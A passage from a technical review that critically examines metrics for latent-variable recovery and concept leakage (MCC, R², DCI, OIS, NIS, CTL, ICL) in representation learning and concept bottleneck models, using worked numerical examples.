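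The claim fails when a blend's weights cancel. As ρ approaches 1, all the latent variables become the same variable, and a blend's absolute correlation with it approaches 1 unless the weights sum to zero. As ρ approaches −1, the same holds for a blend of two variables unless its weights are equal. The experiments used randomly drawn mixtures, whose weights almost never cancel exactly, and the MCC rose to as much as 0.97. But weights that nearly cancel can still keep the correlation low when ρ is further from these limits. At ρ = 0.9, the blend z1 − 0.9·z2 has a correlation of only 0.44 with z1.

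R² does better on invertible mixtures, because a regression can undo them at any correlation. It is unaffected by correlation only if the encoder has lost no information about the latent variables. An encoder that outputs z1 twice, for example, predicts z2 with an R² of ρ², so its average R² rises from 0.5 to 0.905 as ρ goes from 0 to 0.9. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated latent variables because it handles invertible mixtures, and they mark it as unaffected by correlation, but their own experiment with dropped variables shows the same effect.

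| Code | MCC, ρ = 0 | MCC, ρ = 0.9 | R², ρ = 0 | R², ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 and z2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed code | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| z1 twice | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.905 |

When z1 and z2 have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, an encoder that captures no information about z2 beyond what z1 provides gets an MCC of 0.95. An MCC of 0.95 on strongly correlated data is therefore weak evidence of recovery.

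DCI disentanglement (D) was close to zero for nearly every mixture in these experiments. These low scores are correct, since D measures whether each learned variable captures only one latent variable. Joshi and colleagues count them as false negatives because D cannot distinguish a mixture that preserves all the information from a useless code, but informativeness, the companion score, can.

They also wanted to know whether the scores respond to the amount of mixing, which they measured by the condition number κ of the mixing matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretching factor. κ is a poor measure of mixing because every rotation has κ = 1, which they treat as no entanglement, and a rotation by 45 degrees mixes two variables evenly. The mixed code has κ = 3 and a higher MCC than that rotation. So if MCC doesn't follow κ, that isn't evidence of a fault in MCC.

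An evaluator with a simulator can correct for correlation by training the encoder on correlated data but computing the MCC on fresh images with independently drawn latent variables. The mixed code then scores 0.894 again. However, a trained network may behave differently on combinations of latent values that it rarely saw in training.

### Lost latent variables

Next, Joshi and colleagues let the encoder output only some of ten latent variables, each perfectly recovered up to scale. Their MCC stayed at 1.0 even when only one remained, because it averages over matched pairs and so leaves out any latent variable the encoder dropped.

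This failure comes from dividing the sum of correlations by the number of pairs. Dividing by d instead gives an encoder with three of ten independent variables a score of 0.3, but it makes the score too low when variables are redundant. In the circuit, the code (T, I) would get 0.5 although it contains all the information. The usual average gives it 1, but also gives 1 to the code (T, R), which has lost the current.

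When all ten variables were independent, R² correctly fell in proportion to the number of variables the encoder dropped. When z2 = z1³ and the encoder dropped only z2, R² stayed near 1, because a nonlinear regression could reconstruct z2 from z1. For a Gaussian z1, a linear regression explains only 60% of the variance of z1³, so the average over ten variables would be 0.96. Joshi and colleagues define R² with a linear regression but elsewhere describe a nonlinear one, which makes their results for this score harder to reproduce.

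None of the scores accounted for joint redundancy, where one variable is a function of two others. When the encoder dropped such a variable, R² and DCI disentanglement fell just as they did for the loss of an independent variable, while the MCC stayed at 1.0. Pairwise correlations cannot reveal this redundancy. If V = I·R, and I and R are independent with mean zero, V is uncorrelated with both. The drop in R² reflects the regression used in the experiment more than a limit of R² itself, because V is an exact function of I and R, and a regression that can learn to multiply would predict it perfectly given enough data.

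The findings on DCI conflict. Joshi and colleagues prove that D tends to 1 when the encoder drops independent variables, and report perfect disentanglement with nine of ten lost, but another of their plots shows D declining steadily. The scaling of the importances probably explains the conflict. Their proof assumes that a lost variable has no importance for any learned variable. But if the software scales the importances for each latent variable to add up to 1, as in the original version of DCI, a lost variable's importances also add up to 1, even though they reflect only noise. If nine of ten variables are retained and the lost variable's importance is spread evenly over the nine learned variables, each learned variable has shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and D is 0.86. If only one is retained, the single learned variable has an importance of 1 for all ten latent variables, and D is 0.

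### More learned variables than latent ones

Researchers who analyse a large pretrained network usually don't know d, and the network has far more learned variables than the data has factors. With twice as many learned variables as latent ones, all the main scores still separated entangled codes from disentangled ones. At higher ratios, two of them moved in misleading directions. (Joshi and colleagues list ratios up to 3 for this experiment but quote results at 10.)

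The MCC fell for codes that spread each latent variable over several learned ones. For example, an encoder may output sin(z1) and cos(z1) instead of z1. The sine is about 0.48 at both z1 = 0.5 and z1 = 2.64, but the cosine is 0.88 at the first and −0.88 at the second. The two outputs together determine the angle, but MCC uses only the one that correlates better with z1. To test codes with more than two learned variables per latent variable, the study divided the range of each latent variable into intervals, with one learned variable active in each. The MCC fell from about 0.85 with two learned variables to about 0.65 with ten.

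The reason is easiest to see in a simple case where z1 is uniformly distributed and each learned variable is 1 inside its interval and 0 outside. The highest correlation between z1 and any one learned variable falls from 0.82 with three intervals to 0.52 with ten, because each variable distinguishes a smaller part of the range from the rest.

Whether the fall in MCC is an error depends on the claim being tested. Joshi and colleagues define recovery under unequal dimensions as having one learned variable for each recovered latent variable. A code that spreads each latent variable over several learned variables doesn't meet that definition, so a low MCC is correct by their standard. It is a false negative only if the claim is that a separate group of learned variables encodes each latent variable. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 for these codes because each learned variable still encoded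 only one latent variable.

For linearly entangled codes, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 learned variables per latent variable to about 0.80 with ten. A likely cause is that the regression selects the least mixed learned variables. Among fifty random blends of five latent variables, some will consist mostly of z1, and a sparse regression will use those to predict z1. The other blends are as mixed as before, but they get little importance and therefore little weight in the score.

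Selection can raise MCC too. If a representation evenly mixes two independent variables, z1 and z2, adding the blends z1 + 0.1·z2 and 0.1·z1 + z2 raises its MCC from 0.707 to 0.995. That score might be acceptable to a user who needs only one good learned variable per latent variable, but it would mislead a user who picks a learned variable at random and expects it to have a single meaning.

Joshi and colleagues describe R² as robust to extra dimensions in an opening figure but mark it as failing in their summary table. The detailed results support the table. R² remained stable when the variables were duplicated, but it collapsed for a code that combined nonlinear versions of the latent variables with extra learned variables that each depended on several of them. Duplicating the variables, up to scale, was the only change that left all the scores intact at every ratio.

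### Noise

A code unrelated to the data should score about 0. Joshi and colleagues drew learned variables at random and report an MCC of 0.83 when the number of learned variables equaled the number of latent variables and was half the number of samples (m/n = 0.5).

The MCC is above 0 because it searches for the best match. In n samples, the correlation between two unrelated variables is rarely exactly 0; it varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The search picks out the largest of these accidents. For many learned variables, the largest of m such correlations is about

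√(2·log m / n)

with the natural logarithm. Joshi and colleagues conclude that m/n governs the noise level and that MCC is unreliable when m/n is 0.1 or more.

The formula doesn't support a fixed threshold on m/n, because it depends on m and n separately. When m/n is 0.1, it gives 0.25 for m = 5 and n = 50, 0.125 for m = 50 and n = 500, and 0.02 for m = 4,096 and n = 40,960. The 0.1 threshold is a rule of thumb at best, and it is most lenient for small samples, where it should be strictest.

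The 0.83 is also hard to reconstruct. Joshi and colleagues don't state m, d and n for it. They print values of the formula next to their measured scores, giving 0.21, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.68 for m/n of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. These values match m = 10 with 100, 50, 20 and 10 samples, so the 0.83 would belong to ten learned variables and 20 samples. But the best of ten noise correlations in 20 samples averages only about 0.42, and a one-to-one matching can't exceed that on average, because at best it gives each latent variable its best partner.

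Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to heavier tails in small samples. But it is the t-statistic computed from a correlation that has heavy tails, while the correlation itself cannot exceed 1 and has lighter tails than a Gaussian. Other sizes don't explain the gap either. With Gaussian latent variables, m = d and m/n = 0.5, the expected MCC is below 0.67 for any m of at least 2. The gap may arise because the software computed the correlations on the held-out fifth of the data. With four samples, the best of ten noise correlations averages 0.91, so a score of 0.83 would be possible. But Joshi and colleagues mention that split only for R² and DCI.

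At realistic sizes the noise level is much lower. The paper's examples of risky settings include a benchmark with 64 learned variables and 500 labelled samples, where noise would give an MCC of about 0.12, and a language model with 4,096 learned variables and a few hundred samples. With 400 samples, noise would give about 0.19 in the language model setting. Chance can't explain an MCC of 0.9 in either setting, though it could explain much of a score of 0.25.

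R² stayed near 0 for noise at every sample size tested, because the evaluator computes it on held-out data. DCI disentanglement rose moderately when samples were scarce. A regression on noise may pick up a few accidental predictors, and the disentanglement score does not account for how little they predict.

No formula gives the noise level for every score and sample size, so it is safest to measure it directly. Joshi and colleagues suggest in their checklist scoring a random or constant encoder with the same m, d and n. A constant encoder won't work for MCC, because a constant has no variance and its correlation is undefined. Shuffling is better. It pairs each row of learned variables with a randomly chosen row of latent variables, which destroys every real relation between the two but preserves the distribution of the learned variables and their correlations with one another.

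*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same method for scores that compare two representations. Many of these scores also have a noise level above zero, which grows with the number of dimensions at a fixed sample size and distorts the score even when the representations share a real signal. A wide network can therefore score higher than a narrow one just because it has more dimensions.

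### Trained encoders

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed all these codes, so the tests show that a score can fail, but not how often it fails on codes produced by training. The tests also leave out discrete latent variables, such as the shape of an object, and encoders with random outputs, which include the standard variational autoencoder.

Yao and colleagues simulated latent variables with linear causal relations, passed three of them through an invertible neural network, and trained an encoder with one output that should recover only z1. Over 50 datasets of 4,096 observations, that output predicted z1 with an average R² of 0.998, but it also predicted z2 with an R² of 0.75 and z3 with 0.80.

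When latent variables are correlated, a learned variable can predict several of them even if the encoder hasn't mixed them. If z2 = a·z1 + e, with e independent of z1, then a perfect copy of z1 predicts z2 with an R² of a²·Var(z1)/(a²·Var(z1) + Var(e)). For a = 1, Var(z1) = 1 and Var(e) = 0.25, this is 0.8. An evaluator who took this R² as a measure of mixing would reject a correct encoder.

Yao and colleagues then deliberately mixed z2 and z3 into the output. R² fell to 0.94 for z1, but it also fell to 0.54 for z2 and 0.66 for z3, probably because the added terms partly cancelled the existing correlations. Judged by these scores, the spoiled output looks less contaminated with z2 and z3 than the clean one. Correlation can therefore cause false readings with a trained encoder as well as with constructed codes.

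### A procedure for evaluators

The evaluator should first state the claimed equivalence class, the correlations between the latent variables, and any constraints among them. In synthetic data, the evaluator can find the effective dimensionality by counting the quantities that the generating program draws freely. A paper that uses the circuit should also state whether the encoder is expected to recover all four quantities or only two that determine the rest.

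The next step is to run the noise baseline by shuffling the rows perhaps a hundred times and reporting the average and highest scores. If the latent variables are correlated, shuffling isn't enough, because it doesn't show what an encoder that recovers only some of them would score. The code that outputs z1 twice is a useful second baseline, with an MCC of 0.95 at ρ = 0.9, much higher than the noise baseline's.

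Encoders being compared should have the same number of learned variables, or each should at least be compared with constructed codes of its own size. Suppose an encoder has 50 learned variables for five latent ones and scores 0.8 on DCI disentanglement. The random linear mixtures in the study scored about the same at that ratio, so this score would not be evidence that the encoder separates the latent variables.

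Finally, the evaluator should report several scores. Joshi and colleagues regard MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement as reliable when the latent variables are independent and m = d. They prefer R² when the latent variables are correlated, and trust no single score when m exceeds d. Their preference for R² is appropriate only for claims of recovery up to a linear map. The choice of scores also depends on sample size. In their experiments, MCC settled by about 100 samples in most settings, while DCI needed about 500, as did R² for codes with nonlinear changes. MIG returned no value with 50 samples.

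For the mixed code with ρ = 0.9 and 1,000 samples, such a report would include an MCC of 0.99, a noise level of about 0.03, a score of 0.95 for z1 alone, and an MCC of 0.89 on independently drawn latent variables. With absolute regression coefficients as importances, DCI disentanglement is 0.08, the same as without correlation, and the linear R² is 1. A reader could infer from these numbers, but not from the MCC of 0.99 alone, that the encoder kept both variables and mixed them linearly.

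## Testing whether a learned concept carries information about other concepts

Suppose a concept bottleneck model for birds has one output for dark wings and another for hooked beaks. Each trait occurs in half of the birds, independently of the other. For dark-winged birds, the wing output is 0.9 if the beak is hooked and 0.7 if it is straight. For light-winged birds, it is 0.3 if the beak is hooked and 0.1 if it is straight. A threshold of 0.5 classifies every bird's wings correctly, and the AUC is 1 because every dark-winged bird gets a higher value than every light-winged one. But the exact value also reveals the shape of the beak. Researchers call this extra information impurity or leakage.

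Leakage is a problem because the species predictor receives the exact concept values. If a user confirms that a straight-beaked bird has dark wings by replacing 0.7 with 1, the new value is closer to those that go with hooked beaks. The predicted species may then change for a reason unrelated to wings.

Concept accuracy cannot reveal this in trained models either. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy. On rendered images of 3D shapes, two models predicted both the concepts and the answer with an accuracy of 1.000. They differed only in the weight given to the concepts during training, which was 0.1 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true labels, the first model did as well as a predictor trained on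 true labels, but the second fell short by 0.674.

### The purity matrix and OIS

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure leakage with OIS and NIS. The evaluator computes both scores by recording the model's outputs and training extra networks to predict labels from those outputs, without any intervention or test of necessity and sufficiency.

OIS starts from the *purity matrix* π, a k × k matrix for k concepts. Entry πᵢⱼ is the AUC of a small neural network that predicts the true label of concept j from learned concept i alone. The diagonal entries measure how well each learned concept predicts its own label, and the other entries measure how well it predicts the labels of the other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues train each network, which has one hidden layer of 32 units, on 80% of the test data and compute its AUC on the remaining 20%.

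The helper has to be nonlinear. Ranking the birds by their wing output puts birds with hooked beaks above those with straight ones in three of the four possible comparisons, which gives an AUC of 0.75. A network that can pick out separate intervals of that output reaches an AUC of 1.

The evaluator then computes a second purity matrix from the true labels, because real concepts are often correlated. If 70% of dark-winged birds and 30% of light-winged birds have hooked beaks, the true wing label predicts the beak with an AUC of 0.7, and a good wing output should do the same. OIS measures the distance between the two matrices:

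OIS = 2 · ‖π(learned) − π(true)‖ / k

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so OIS is twice the root mean square difference between corresponding entries of the two matrices. The factor of 2 makes the maximum 1, since two AUCs normally differ by at most 0.5.

Suppose a model learns two concepts, and its matrix has rows (0.95, 0.70) and (0.65, 0.90). If the true concepts are independent, their matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The differences are −0.05, 0.20, 0.15 and −0.10, their squares add up to 0.075, and OIS is √0.075, or 0.27. If the true labels instead predict each other with an AUC of 0.7, the differences are −0.05, 0, −0.05 and −0.10, and OIS is 0.12. The learned matrix is the same in both cases, but OIS is lower in the second because most of the information the learned concepts carry about each other reflects real correlation between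 the true concepts.

OIS penalizes missing information as well as extra information, so the entry of 0.65 in the second case still counts against the model even though it is too low. This limits what one can infer from the score.

### NIS

Information about a concept may also be spread over several outputs, none of which reveals much alone. NIS looks for this by testing whether the outputs that seem unrelated to a concept can jointly predict it. For each concept j, the evaluator takes these steps:

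1. Compute the absolute correlation between every learned concept and the true label of concept j.
2. Choose a threshold β. The learned concepts whose correlation exceeds β form the *niche* of concept j.
3. Mask the niche, let a network predict concept j from the remaining outputs, and record the AUC.
4. Average the AUC over all concepts.

NIS is the integral of this average over the threshold β from 0 to 1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues approximate it in steps of 0.05. When β is low, the niche contains almost all the outputs, so few remain for the prediction. When β is high, even the output meant for concept j may fall outside that concept's niche.

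Keeping a concept's own output at high thresholds raises the NIS of some pure representations. Suppose an output predicts its concept perfectly, has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and carries no information about anything else. For thresholds below 0.8, the remaining outputs carry no information about the concept, so the AUC is 0.5. From 0.8 upwards, the output itself also remains, so the AUC is 1. NIS is then 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.60, although there is no leakage. Such outputs are common. For example, if an output follows a Gaussian distribution and the concept is present exactly when the output is positive, their correlation is 0.798.

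### Scores of an encoder without information

An encoder whose outputs are unrelated to the image has an AUC of 0.5 everywhere. If the true concepts are independent, its purity matrix is correct off the diagonal and wrong by 0.5 in each of the k diagonal entries. The norm is 0.5·√k, so

OIS = 2 · 0.5·√k / k = 1/√k

A useless encoder gets an OIS of 0.32 with 10 concepts and 0.10 with 100. The score for 100 concepts would look good in most results tables, so a low OIS means little unless concept accuracy is also high.

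This weakness is more severe in NIS, because the useless encoder has an AUC of 0.5 at every threshold and gets the best possible score of 0.5.

The two scores can disagree, as they do for the mixed code. Suppose z1 and z2 are independent Gaussian variables, and each concept is present if its latent variable is positive. Then ẑ1 = 2·z1 + z2 predicts the first concept with an AUC of 0.94 and the second with 0.70. The values below assume unlimited data and the best possible helper networks.

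| Code | OIS | NIS |
|---|---|---|
| z1 and z2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Mixed code | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Outputs unrelated to the data | 0.71 | 0.50 |

OIS ranks the codes sensibly. NIS ranks the useless code first and cannot distinguish the mixed code from the even mixture.

A single leak also affects OIS less as the number of concepts, k, grows. If one output fully reveals one other concept and every other entry of the matrix is correct, one entry is wrong by 0.5 and OIS is 1/k. This is 0.5 in the two-concept bird example, but would be 0.009 in the bird dataset with 112 attributes. An evaluator who wants to know whether the wing output reveals the beak should look at that entry of the matrix instead of the overall score.

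### A hand-made impure code

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested whether existing scores detect impurity. They drew 3,000 vectors of five binary concepts by taking the signs of Gaussian variables with pairwise correlations of 0.25, and encoded them in two ways. In the pure code, each output is a random number between 0.95 and 1 if its concept is present and between 0 and 0.05 if it is absent. In the impure code, they divided each range into 16 intervals, one for each combination of the other four concepts, and drew the number from the matching interval, so any single output determines all five concepts.

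| Code | OIS | NIS | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0.047 | 0.663 | 0.9999 | 0.9993 |
| Impure | 0.226 | 0.724 | 0.9950 | 0.9993 |

Both impurity scores rose significantly, while DCI disentanglement barely moved and MIG did not change.

The result for MIG may reflect its settings more than the score itself. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated mutual information from a histogram with 20 bins, and suspect that such settings matter. If the bins are equally wide, each covers 0.05, the same width as the range in which the impure code stores its extra information, so no score computed from that histogram could have detected it. With bins fine enough to separate the 16 intervals, all outputs would share the same information with every concept, and MIG would fall to about 0.

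OIS underestimates the impurity here as well. The true label of one concept predicts another with an AUC of 0.58, but an output of the impure code could predict it with an AUC of 1. With perfect helper networks, OIS would be 0.75, more than three times the reported value. The helpers probably could not separate the intervals, which are only about 0.003 wide. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues checked that OIS is stable once the helpers have at least 32 hidden units, but they used trained image models, in which the leaked information may be easier to extract. A low OIS therefore shows only that small networks fail to find leakage.

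The pure code's NIS of 0.66 is high because NIS does not correct for real correlation between concepts. Even the true labels would score about 0.63 on this data, since four correlated concepts jointly predict the fifth better than chance. When concepts are correlated, an evaluator should also compute NIS for the true labels and use that value as the baseline instead of 0.5.

### Trained models and safe interventions

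Some trained concept bottleneck models output probabilities between 0 and 1, while others output *logits*, the unbounded numbers used to compute those probabilities. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found more impurity with logits, which have more room for extra information. The exception was NIS, which did not show this difference on 3dshapes, one of the image datasets.

They also reduced the number of hidden units in a model's networks. Impurity rose and concept accuracy fell, and both changed more when they shrank the part that predicts the concepts than the part that predicts the answer. Lower concept accuracy raises OIS even without leakage, so the rise in impurity is weaker evidence of extra information than it seems.

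Another experiment used dSprites, a set of small images of squares, ellipses and hearts, with five binary concepts that fully determine one of eight classes. In 75% of the training images, the researchers gave the background a shade of grey specific to the class. On clean test images, the model trained on these data predicted the concepts about as accurately as a model trained on clean images, but predicted the classes much less accurately. Its OIS and NIS were significantly higher, probably because its concept outputs had also encoded the background, and through it the class.

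To study when users can safely correct concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared a probability model with a logit model on the clean dSprites data. The two had similar concept and task accuracy. The researchers then replaced randomly chosen concepts with their true values. Because the logit model has no natural value for "present", they set its present concepts to the 95th percentile of the output and its absent ones to the 5th. The corrections raised the probability model's task accuracy but significantly lowered the logit model's. The logit model also had considerably higher OIS and NIS.

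The different replacement rules could have caused this, so they repeated the comparison with two logit models that differed only in the network that predicts the class from the concepts. That network had hidden layers of 32 and 16 units in one model and 8 and 4 in the other. The two models had similar concept accuracy, but the larger one was about 4% more accurate on the task. Corrections helped the larger model and harmed the smaller one, which again had the higher OIS and NIS.

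Both comparisons are evidence that impurity makes corrections risky, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a safe level of impurity. A user whose model has an OIS of 0.15 therefore can't tell from that score whether corrections will help.

More supervision did not always give purer concepts. Standard concept bottleneck models were the purest, but concept whitening, which also trains on concept labels, was no purer than methods that used no labels. Among the disentanglement methods, those trained on pairs of images that share a factor had a better NIS but a worse OIS than fully unsupervised ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the codes with the better NIS were also worse at predicting the concepts, so they looked purer partly because they were missing information.

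### OIS and the number of labels

Fokkema and colleagues used OIS to compare concept bottleneck models with a pipeline that first trains an autoencoder without concept labels, using a method from causal representation learning. The pipeline then uses labels only to match the learned variables to concepts and convert their values. In the action sparsity dataset, ten latent variables change over time in response to actions. A concept is present if its variable is above the midpoint of its range, and the answer is "yes" if at least two of three selected concepts are present. The table gives averages over 10 runs from the June 2025 version of their paper and uses the linear version of the pipeline.

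| Model | OIS, 20 labels | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Task accuracy, 20 labels | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE pipeline | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| iVAE pipeline | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Hard concept bottleneck | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

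(DMS-VAE and iVAE are two kinds of autoencoder. A hard model passes on only zeros and ones, and a concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector.)

With 10,000 labels, the plain concept bottleneck model is purer than the DMS-VAE pipeline, at 0.07 against 0.12 (lower is purer). With 20 labels, the pipeline is purer, at 0.63 against 0.92, and its task accuracy is also much higher.

However, the OIS values for 20 labels are hard to interpret as leakage. An encoder with no information would get 0.32 for ten concepts if the evaluator had plenty of data. A score of 0.92 would require nearly every output to predict nearly every concept, which is implausible for a model with a task accuracy of 0.60.

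Sampling error is a more likely explanation, because the number of labels also limited the data used to compute the score. If Fokkema and colleagues kept the usual 80/20 split, the helper networks had 16 training cases and 4 test cases when there were 20 labels. With two positive and two negative test cases, the AUC of a useless predictor has a standard deviation of 0.32. The squares in the formula prevent positive and negative errors from cancelling, so noise of this size alone would put OIS at about 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.26 for 100 labels, 0.08 for 1,000 and 0.03 for 10,000. Much of the decline along each row may therefore reflect better measurement rather than purer concepts.

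Results from the two pipelines confirm that OIS does little to distinguish between models on small samples. With 20 labels, DMS-VAE predicted 83% of concept labels correctly and matched 8% of concepts to the wrong variable (a permutation error of 0.08), while iVAE predicted 66% correctly and mismatched 65%. Yet the two models had the same OIS at 20 labels and at 100, and their scores differed only at 1,000.

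The concept embedding model is the exception to the decline. Its OIS rose from 0.40 with 1,000 labels to 0.57 with 10,000. Fokkema and colleagues attribute its high impurity to its vectors, which have room for information about other concepts. The noise should shrink with more data, so this increase is probably leakage.

On rendered images of 3D objects with seven concepts, the best pipeline scored 0.09 with 10,000 labels, compared with 0.18 for the concept bottleneck model. The bottleneck model's advantage on the action sparsity data therefore does not carry over to these images.

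Fokkema and colleagues also report that their pipelines consistently got a perfect NIS, including the iVAE pipeline, whose concept accuracy was only 70% even with 10,000 labels. They interpret a low OIS with a high NIS as a sign that only combinations of outputs reveal a concept. This is reasonable if the concepts are independent and each output is strongly correlated with its own concept. Otherwise, real correlation or the threshold effect described above can produce the same pattern.

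### Measures based on mutual information

Recent work distinguishes two kinds of leakage. A learned concept shows *interconcept leakage* when it carries more information about another concept than its own true label does, and *task leakage* when it carries more information about the answer than that label does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y), where I is mutual information, ĉᵢ the learned concept, y the answer and cᵢ the true label.

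OIS and NIS cannot detect task leakage when the leaked information is unrelated to the other concepts. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the tumour-grade output encodes signs of spread, the model gives better recommendations, but a doctor who corrects the grade will unknowingly change that information too. OIS stays at 0 as long as spread is unrelated to the other concepts.

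They therefore define a concepts-task leakage score (CTL) and an interconcept leakage score (ICL):

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)·H(cⱼ)))

H is entropy, and the overall scores are averages over concepts or pairs of concepts. Missing information raises OIS, but it does not count as leakage here because of the maximum with 0.

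For the bird example, suppose the answer is "yes" if the bird has dark wings or a hooked beak, a rule that Parisini and colleagues use in a synthetic test. The answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true wing label gives 0.31 of these bits, a share of 0.38, and the leaky wing output gives all of them, so CTL for the wing output is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. CTL for the beak output is 0, so the average is 0.31. The wing output has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. The beak output has an entropy of 1 bit, and the two outputs share 1 bit, so ICL is 1/√2, or 0.71.

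| Outputs | OIS | NIS | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Wing output also encodes the beak | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Both outputs also encode an irrelevant light or dark background | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Outputs unrelated to the image | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

OIS and ICL differ in the background row because OIS compares learned concepts with true labels, whereas ICL compares learned concepts with one another and so is also affected by irrelevant information they share. CTL would not detect the leaked information about the beak if the answer depended only on the wings. CTL and ICL do not measure missing information, so they too give the useless outputs a perfect score and also need to be reported alongside concept accuracy.

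Dividing by entropy in ICL works as intended for discrete outputs. For continuous outputs, the usual definition of entropy gives 0 or a negative number for any variable between 0 and 1, so the value of ICL depends on how the software estimates entropy. CTL avoids this problem because it divides only by the entropy of the answer.

### How the newer scores compare

Parisini and colleagues tested the scores on hard concept bottleneck models, which they regard as leakage-free by construction. These models learn the concepts separately from the task and pass on only zeros and ones. CTL and ICL were close to 0, but OIS was clearly above 0 and often as high as in models with substantial leakage.

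*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* describes leakage as a problem for hard concepts too, so hard models may not be free of it. A binary output can leak information through its errors. If it indicates dark wings for every bird with a hooked beak and is correct for all other birds, it carries 0.31 bits about the beak. But its accuracy is then only 75%, and an accurate hard model makes few errors through which to leak information. For accurate models, the high OIS more likely comes from noise in the helper networks, and the objection to OIS holds.

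Their stronger objection to NIS is that it tended to be lower in models with more leakage. They also note that it does not fall to zero for hard models, but it isn't supposed to, since its best value is 0.5.

They also computed how strongly each score correlates with the accuracy that a model loses when true labels replace all its predicted concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL and from −0.06 to 0.82 for OIS. On photographs of skin lesions, it was −0.06 for OIS and 0.49 for CTL. The correlations were significant at the 5% level on all eight datasets for CTL, on five for ICL and on three for OIS.

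Parisini and colleagues conclude that both new scores outperform OIS on every dataset. This is true of CTL, but OIS had a slightly higher correlation with lost task accuracy than ICL on three of the eight. Comparing the scores this way also favours CTL, because lost task accuracy depends on information about the answer, which only CTL measures directly. The correlations therefore don't show which score is better for testing whether the wing output carries information about the beak.

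Researchers also disagree about whether all leakage is bad. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that interconcept leakage is always undesirable, but that task leakage, if well controlled, can be useful when the concepts are too few to determine the answer. It defines task leakage as I(y; x | c) > 0, meaning that the image x contains information about the answer y beyond the concepts c. If c stands for the true concept labels, task leakage is a property of the dataset, as in the biopsy example, and no change to the encoder can remove it.

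One can also try to prevent leakage during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* adds a penalty on the mutual information between the image and the learned concepts. On the bird photographs, the penalty raised the class accuracy of a jointly trained model with probability outputs from 0.708 to about 0.727, and its concept accuracy from 0.956 to as much as 0.961. The wing output example at the start shows why accuracy gains alone are not evidence of purer concepts. The penalty also applies to all information from the image, including information the concepts need.

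Parisini and colleagues found that giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage but never removed it in models with probability or logit outputs. Above a weight of about 10, task performance fell or leakage rose again. They found both kinds of leakage in concept embedding models, in line with the high OIS that Fokkema and colleagues measured. Some of the leakier embedding models responded better to corrected concepts, so a good response to corrections does not show that an embedding model's concepts are pure.

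## Changing a true latent variable and watching the learned ones

If an evaluator raises z1 by 1 while holding z2 fixed, ẑ1 rises by 2 and ẑ2 by 1. These changes equal the weights of z1 in the mixed code, whatever the correlation between z1 and z2.

If z1 and z2 have variance 1 and correlation ρ, regressing ẑ1 and ẑ2 on z1 alone in observed data instead gives slopes of 2 + ρ and 1 + 2ρ.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
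|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of ẑ1 on z1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Slope of ẑ2 on z1 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Change in ẑ1 when z1 rises by 1 and z2 is fixed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Change in ẑ2 when z1 rises by 1 and z2 is fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At ρ = 0.9, the regression suggests that both learned variables follow z1 about equally.

Adding z2 to the regression recovers the slopes 2 and 1 for any ρ between −1 and 1, but only if the evaluator has guessed the shape of the relation correctly. When the code is noisy, it also needs more data, because the correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated slopes by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. An intervention avoids the problem by producing the combinations of z1 and z2 that the data lack, but it requires a simulator that can render them or an apparatus with controllable inputs.

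### Fixing one factor: the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores

Higgins and colleagues proposed the BetaVAE score in 2017, along with the BetaVAE training method. A simulator renders pairs of images, giving both images in a pair the same value of one latent variable and drawing the others at random for each image. The evaluator encodes both images, takes the absolute difference in each learned variable and averages it over many pairs. The score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts from these averages which latent variable the pairs shared.

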